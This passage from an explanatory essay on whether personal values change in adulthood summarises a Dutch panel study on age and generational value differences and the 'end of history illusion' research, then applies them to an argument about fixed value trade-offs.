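Age raises a separate difficulty. If people of sixty care more about tradition than people of twenty, they may have changed as they grew older, or they may always have cared more because of when they were born. *Individual and Generational Value Change in an Adult Population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) uses twelve years of answers from a Dutch panel to separate these explanations, and reports differences of both kinds.

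These findings are strong evidence that the priorities people report change during adult life. They are much weaker evidence against some deeper value staying fixed, because no questionnaire measures such a value. The questionnaires also don't directly measure how much of one thing people would trade for another. A person could give leisure and income the same ratings at forty as at twenty-five and still want more money to give up an hour of leisure.

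### The feeling of having finished changing

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) examined how far to trust people's feeling that they know their own values and can't imagine them being very different. Its studies included more than 19,000 participants aged 18 to 68. In the study of values, over 7,000 people filled in a short version of Schwartz's questionnaire. Some then answered as they thought they would have ten years earlier, and others as they thought they would in ten years' time. At every age, people remembered more change over the past decade than people ten years younger expected over the next. For example, people of forty recalled more change since they were thirty than people of thirty expected by forty.

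The result might reflect inaccurate memory rather than poor foresight, since people may exaggerate how different they used to be. The researchers checked this for personality, using a panel of 3,808 American adults who had taken a test twice, about ten years apart. People remembered about as much change as the panel showed, but predicted less. The check did not cover values, so the result for values depends more on people's memories.

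In another of the studies, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favorite band play in ten years. Others said they would pay $80 to see their favorite band from ten years ago play within the next week. Taste in music isn't a core value, and a band may lose its appeal because it gets worse. Even so, the first group priced the concert as if their taste would last, and the second group's answers suggest that it often doesn't.

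LaSota's picture probably owes some of its appeal to the same feeling. A woman of twenty-five may be certain that an hour of her time is worth $30 to her and always will be. If that figure has risen to $50 by the time she is forty, she may be just as certain that it will stay at $50.
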